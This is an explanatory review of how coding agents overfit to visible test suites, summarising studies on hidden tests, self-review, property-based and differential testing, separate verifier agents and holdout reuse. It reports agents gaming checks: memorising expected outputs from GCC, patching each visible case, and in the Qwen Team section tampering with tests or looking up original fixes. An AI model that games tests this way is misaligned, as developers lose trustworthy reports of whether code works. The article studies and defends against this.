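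Zhao and colleagues attribute the compiler's result to conflicting demands on tightly coupled code. For instance, an agent that changes the memory layout of data structures to pass one new test might break function calls that another test relies on. An agent can also write a separate patch for each visible combination, which raises the visible score but doesn't help on the hidden ones.

The pass rate on the added tests would help show whether an agent lacks information or ability.

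| Added visible combinations | Hidden combinations | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The agent had lacked information |
| Fail | Fail | The agent lacks the ability or the time |
| Pass | Fail | The agent overfits the added tests too |

Zhao and colleagues report only the gaps for this experiment, and a gap can shrink even if the program doesn't improve. Suppose a program passes all 15 single-feature tests and 40% of any set of tests that combine features. Its gap is 60 points. If the developer adds 15 combination tests to the visible suite, the same program passes 21 of 30 visible tests, or 70%, and its gap falls to 30 points. If Zhao and colleagues calculated visible scores on the enlarged suites, this effect could explain part of the SQL improvement. That improvement also amounts to only about three of the task's 11 hidden tests.

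Adding more tests of the same kind can leave a fault undetected. Claude's C Compiler passes GCC's entire collection of more than 900 test programs. Those programs are all valid, so they can't reveal that the compiler also accepts invalid ones.

### Telling the agent less about the tests

If agents overfit because they can see exactly what a test checks, hiding the test might help. Ahmed and colleagues tried this in their bug-fixing study, where a model revised patches until they passed a model-written test. In the original version, the model saw the test's code and some hints, such as which line seemed to be at fault. They also tried hiding only the test's code, and then telling the model only whether the patch had passed.

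| What the model saw | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: repaired patches | Of these, wrong | GPT-4o: repaired patches | Of these, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test and hints | 22 | 14 (63.6%) | 22 | 13 (59.1%) |
| Hints only | 18 | 13 (72.2%) | 17 | 12 (70.6%) |
| Pass or fail only | 14 | 8 (57.1%) | 16 | 11 (68.8%) |

With the test hidden, 57% to 72% of the repaired patches were still wrong. The number of correct patches fell from eight to five or six for Claude, and from nine to five for GPT-4o. The samples are too small to rank the versions, because the 95% confidence interval for 8 wrong patches out of 14 is about 33% to 79%, which includes every other rate in the table.

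Pass-or-fail feedback still lets a model revise until something passes. It also removes information the model could use to fix the underlying fault, so more of its revisions are guesses.

Ahmed and colleagues also noticed a possible warning sign of overfitting. On average, the visible test ran 95% of a correct patch's changed lines and 90% of an overfitted patch's. Lines that no test runs are a sensible place to look for faults, but with averages this close, a filter based on untested lines would probably flag many correct patches. They leave testing such a filter to future work.

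### Asking the agent to review itself

In their earlier study of GPU kernels and heuristic algorithms, Zhao and colleagues had models review their own searches. The model read the search history, including code changes and scores, and judged whether the search was exploiting the benchmark. If the model flagged exploitation, that judgment went into the prompts for later steps. The review didn't change the visible tests or the score.

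The table shows how often only the visible score improved, averaged over three models.

| When the model reviewed its search | GPU kernels | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After a random 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After a random 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After a random 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After every new best visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing every new best score gave the best result on kernels and the worst on algorithms. There is no obvious reason why reviewing after 15% of steps should help when 10% and 20% don't, so chance probably explains some of the pattern, especially with only ten algorithm problems. The search also kept selecting versions by visible score, whatever the model had concluded about them.

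Outside review seems to work better against deliberate exploits when it affects what a model learns. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team used one model to screen out training tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests. They also monitored the trained model for behaviour such as looking up the original fix or tampering with tests. With both measures, the share of problems the model solved by hacking on three versions of SWE-bench fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share it solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

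SWE-Marathon's layered checks also gave no credit for any bypass its audit found. But neither result shows that monitoring would catch a failure that involves no cheating, such as a database with separate handlers. The Qwen Team argues that no fixed check will stay effective as models improve.

### Checking general properties

A property is a statement that must hold for every valid input. In property-based testing, a tool generates many inputs and looks for one that breaks the property. Most systems in which a model repeatedly writes and tests code still rely on individual examples, according to *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (2025).

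A sorting function needs two properties: the output must be in ascending order, and every number must appear as often as it did in the input. The faulty sort that removes repeats breaks the second property whenever a list contains a repeat, as about 28% of random lists of three digits do. Checking this property on ten random lists of three digits would miss the bug less than 4% of the time.

A property can also compare two runs of a program. For example, a tool could add harmless spaces to a C program and check that its output stays the same. This would expose the table of memorised answers, even if nobody knew the correct output.

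Someone still has to think of the properties. *Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Opus 5 write them for 25 applications that coding agents had built, and compared properties written from the requirements document before the model opened the code with properties written from the code alone.

| | Properties from the requirements first | Properties from the code |
|---|---|---|
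| Tests written | 566 | 1,384 |
| Likely bugs found | 126 | 113 |
| Found by this method alone | 56 | 43 |
| Of these, errors in logic or in how the program's state changes | 61% | 31% |
| Of these, errors in handling input | 16% | 49% |

Both methods found another 70 bugs. A property taken from the code can't expose a rule that the code applies consistently but wrongly. The requirements, however, rarely mention malformed or oversized inputs. The prompts also differed in other ways, so the source of the properties may not explain the whole difference. Another Opus 5 agent judged which failures were real bugs, and the researchers checked 25 of them by hand.

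The choice of source mattered less on established Python libraries with planted bugs, where the two methods found 88% and 85% of the bugs. Both agents had the libraries' documentation, which mostly described individual functions rather than how people would use them together.

An agent can also wrongly reject a valid test. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) describes a tool in which the agent reviews each failure before reporting it, partly by checking whether the code claims to have the property being tested. If the agent decides the failure is a false alarm, it revises the test. When the code's comments contain a misunderstanding, this step could remove the test that would have revealed it.

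### Comparing with a working program

Differential testing runs new inputs through both the program being tested and a trusted program that does the same job, then compares the outputs. For a C compiler, GCC could supply the expected output for any number of new test programs. The agent that wrote the table of memorised answers also got them from GCC, so the final comparison has to use inputs created after the agent has finished. A disagreement doesn't always mean the new program is wrong, because the trusted program has its own faults and arbitrary choices. Most new software also has no trusted program to compare it with.

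A working program can also help before the agent writes any code. In *SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026), one agent studied an existing program, trying unusual inputs, deliberate errors and combinations of options, and wrote a detailed specification. A second agent then used the specification to rebuild the program. Both agents could read the documentation and run the original but not see its source code.

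They tested this on 200 command-line programs and compared it with a single agent that explored and coded in the same session.

| Model | Hidden tests passed, single agent | Hidden tests passed, specification first | Cost per program, single agent | Cost per program, specification first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59.0% | 65.1% | $2.54 | $5.85 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.7% | 40.8% | $2.56 | $3.79 |
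| GPT-5.4-mini | 39.1% | 41.8% | $0.35 | $0.53 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 27.5% | 31.4% | $2.03 | $3.17 |

The improvement was 3 to 7 points, and the cost rose by 48% to 130%. In one task, a single agent using GPT-5.5 read the full list of the original program's function groups on its fourth turn, then left six of them out of its own version, which caused 126 test failures. A written specification keeps such details available until the agent needs them.

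The extra spending might account for some of the improvement. Chen and colleagues point out that the single agents always stopped before reaching their turn limit, but an instruction to keep exploring might have helped them too. The agents also had no visible test suite, so the study measures correctness rather than the gap.

Better information didn't prevent every failure. Chen and colleagues examined 50 test failures. In 52% of them, the specification described the behaviour correctly and completely, but the code didn't follow it. In another 40%, the specification was incomplete, wrong or too vague.

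### Can agents write reliable checks?

*SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can turn a written requirement into fair checks. Each of the 291 tasks gives the agent one requirement from a real Python project and an implementation to read. The agent is instructed to treat the requirement, not the implementation, as the standard.

The researchers ran the agent's checks on a correct implementation, a faulty one that passes the project's own tests, and alternative implementations that also meet the requirement. Reliable checks reject only the faulty implementation.

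| Model | Caught the fault | Rejected a valid implementation | Judged every implementation correctly | Cost per requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% | $1.48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% | $0.74 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% | $1.79 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% | $0.43 |

Even these results may overstate how well the agents did, because more alternative implementations could reveal further mistakes in the checks. The checks were a bigger weakness than the choice of inputs. For Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, roughly three-quarters of the missed faults remained undetected even with inputs known to expose them.

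Agents also copied the code they had read. When Zhong and colleagues repeated the experiment on 100 of the tasks with the faulty implementation as the example, the share of tasks with fully correct judgments fell by 19 to 31 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 caught the fault in 33% of tasks, down from 66%. An agent that tests its own faulty program is in a similar position, because it has also read faulty code.

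### Separating the builder from the tester

Sion and April propose that a verifying agent write its first tests without seeing the code. A person first approves a list of what the program must demonstrate before release. The verifier then writes tests from the specification and freezes them before reading the code and adding more tests. When the program fails a test, the builder gets an example of the failure, but not the test's code or a suggested fix. The verifier reports what it could and couldn't confirm, and the person decides whether to release the program.

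The experiment covered the testing steps but not the approved list or the final report. It measured how often each set of tests caught the 46 planted faults over five runs of each service.

| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults caught | Extra tokens per service |
|---|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% | None |
| A separate agent, from the specification only | 90.6% | 67,000 |
| A separate agent, from the specification and then the code | 95.4% | 126,000 |
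| The same two steps with another provider's model | 85.1% | 70,000 |

Starting with a fresh context helped, but switching the verifier from Claude Sonnet 5.5 to GPT-5.5 removed the benefit. The experiment tested only one pair of models, so it can't show whether the provider or the model's ability caused the difference.

Only 0.7% to 2.3% of the verifiers' tests were wrong, but even rare errors matter if a single failed test blocks a release. At a 0.7% error rate, a suite of 100 tests has about a 50% chance of containing at least one wrong test. In the experiment, the two-step verifier's tests would have blocked 8 of 15 correct programs. The researchers first counted 14 because a fault in their test runner made many valid tests fail. Since no builder produced a faulty program, the study can't show how well the scheme would reduce a real gap.

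### Why a hidden suite wears out

A hidden test suite gives a fair score only while the program doesn't depend on its results. Suppose an agent writes 50 versions, each of which handles 70% of all possible feature combinations correctly, and the developer keeps the one that scores highest on 100 hidden tests. The scores would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, so the chosen version would typically score about 80%, even though it is no better than the others.

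The problem can get worse when each result also influences the next version. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) analyses this problem for reused data. One of its arguments is based on how much information has leaked. If a developer gives an agent k yes-or-no answers, there are at most 2^k possible sequences of answers. Each sequence can lead to a different final program, so the risk of a misleading score can be up to 2^k times the risk for a program chosen in advance.

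Combining this with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives a limit that holds with 95% confidence:

overstatement ≤ √((k ln 2 + ln 20) / 2n)

Here n is the number of hidden tests, which must be a random sample, and the overstatement is the hidden score minus the true pass rate. With 299 tests, as for SpecBench's C compiler, the limit is 7 percentage points if the agent gets no feedback. It rises to 25 points after 50 pass-or-fail answers, and to 69 points if each of those answers gives the exact pass rate. These are worst-case limits, and the overstatement with real agents would probably be much smaller, but they are still a reason for developers to reveal as little as possible about a hidden suite.

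Dwork and colleagues also designed Thresholdout, which compares the visible and hidden scores. If the two are close, it reports only that they are close. Otherwise, it returns a score with random noise added. Thresholdout can answer an enormous number of questions, but only while the number of times the scores disagree stays below roughly the square of the number of hidden examples. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also notes this limit.

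Thresholdout would suit hidden tests that are variants of the visible ones. It would suit SpecBench less well, because SpecBench's hidden tests are harder by design, so visible and hidden scores would often differ even for programs that hadn't overfitted. A simpler approach is to move a hidden test into the visible suite once the developer has shown the agent that it failed, and add a new hidden test in its place.

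### What a team could do today

The steps below have some support, though mostly from single studies.

| Step | Measured support | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Write a detailed specification before coding | Four models passed more hidden tests when they could study a working program first | 48% to 130% more spending |
| Show the agent some combined features | The gap shrank on the SQL database but grew on the C compiler | Writing the tests |
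| Have a separate agent write tests before it reads the code | It caught more planted faults in three small services | 67,000 tokens or more per service, and some wrong tests |
| Check properties taken from the requirements | They exposed likely bugs that properties taken from the code missed | Someone must confirm the bugs |
| Keep some hidden tests for one final score | Theory supports it, but it measures the gap rather than reducing it | The results can't guide repairs |

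There is too little evidence to rely on hiding test details or asking agents to review their own code. Nobody seems to have measured the steps in the table together, or shown that any of them consistently reduces the gap on long programs.

A team with little time could write a dozen tests that combine features, then show the agent half of them and keep the other half for the final score. If the program passes the visible half but fails the hidden half, the agent has probably overfitted to the visible combinations too. If it fails both halves, more such tests probably won't help, and the team could instead give the agent more time, a stronger model or a shared design to build on.
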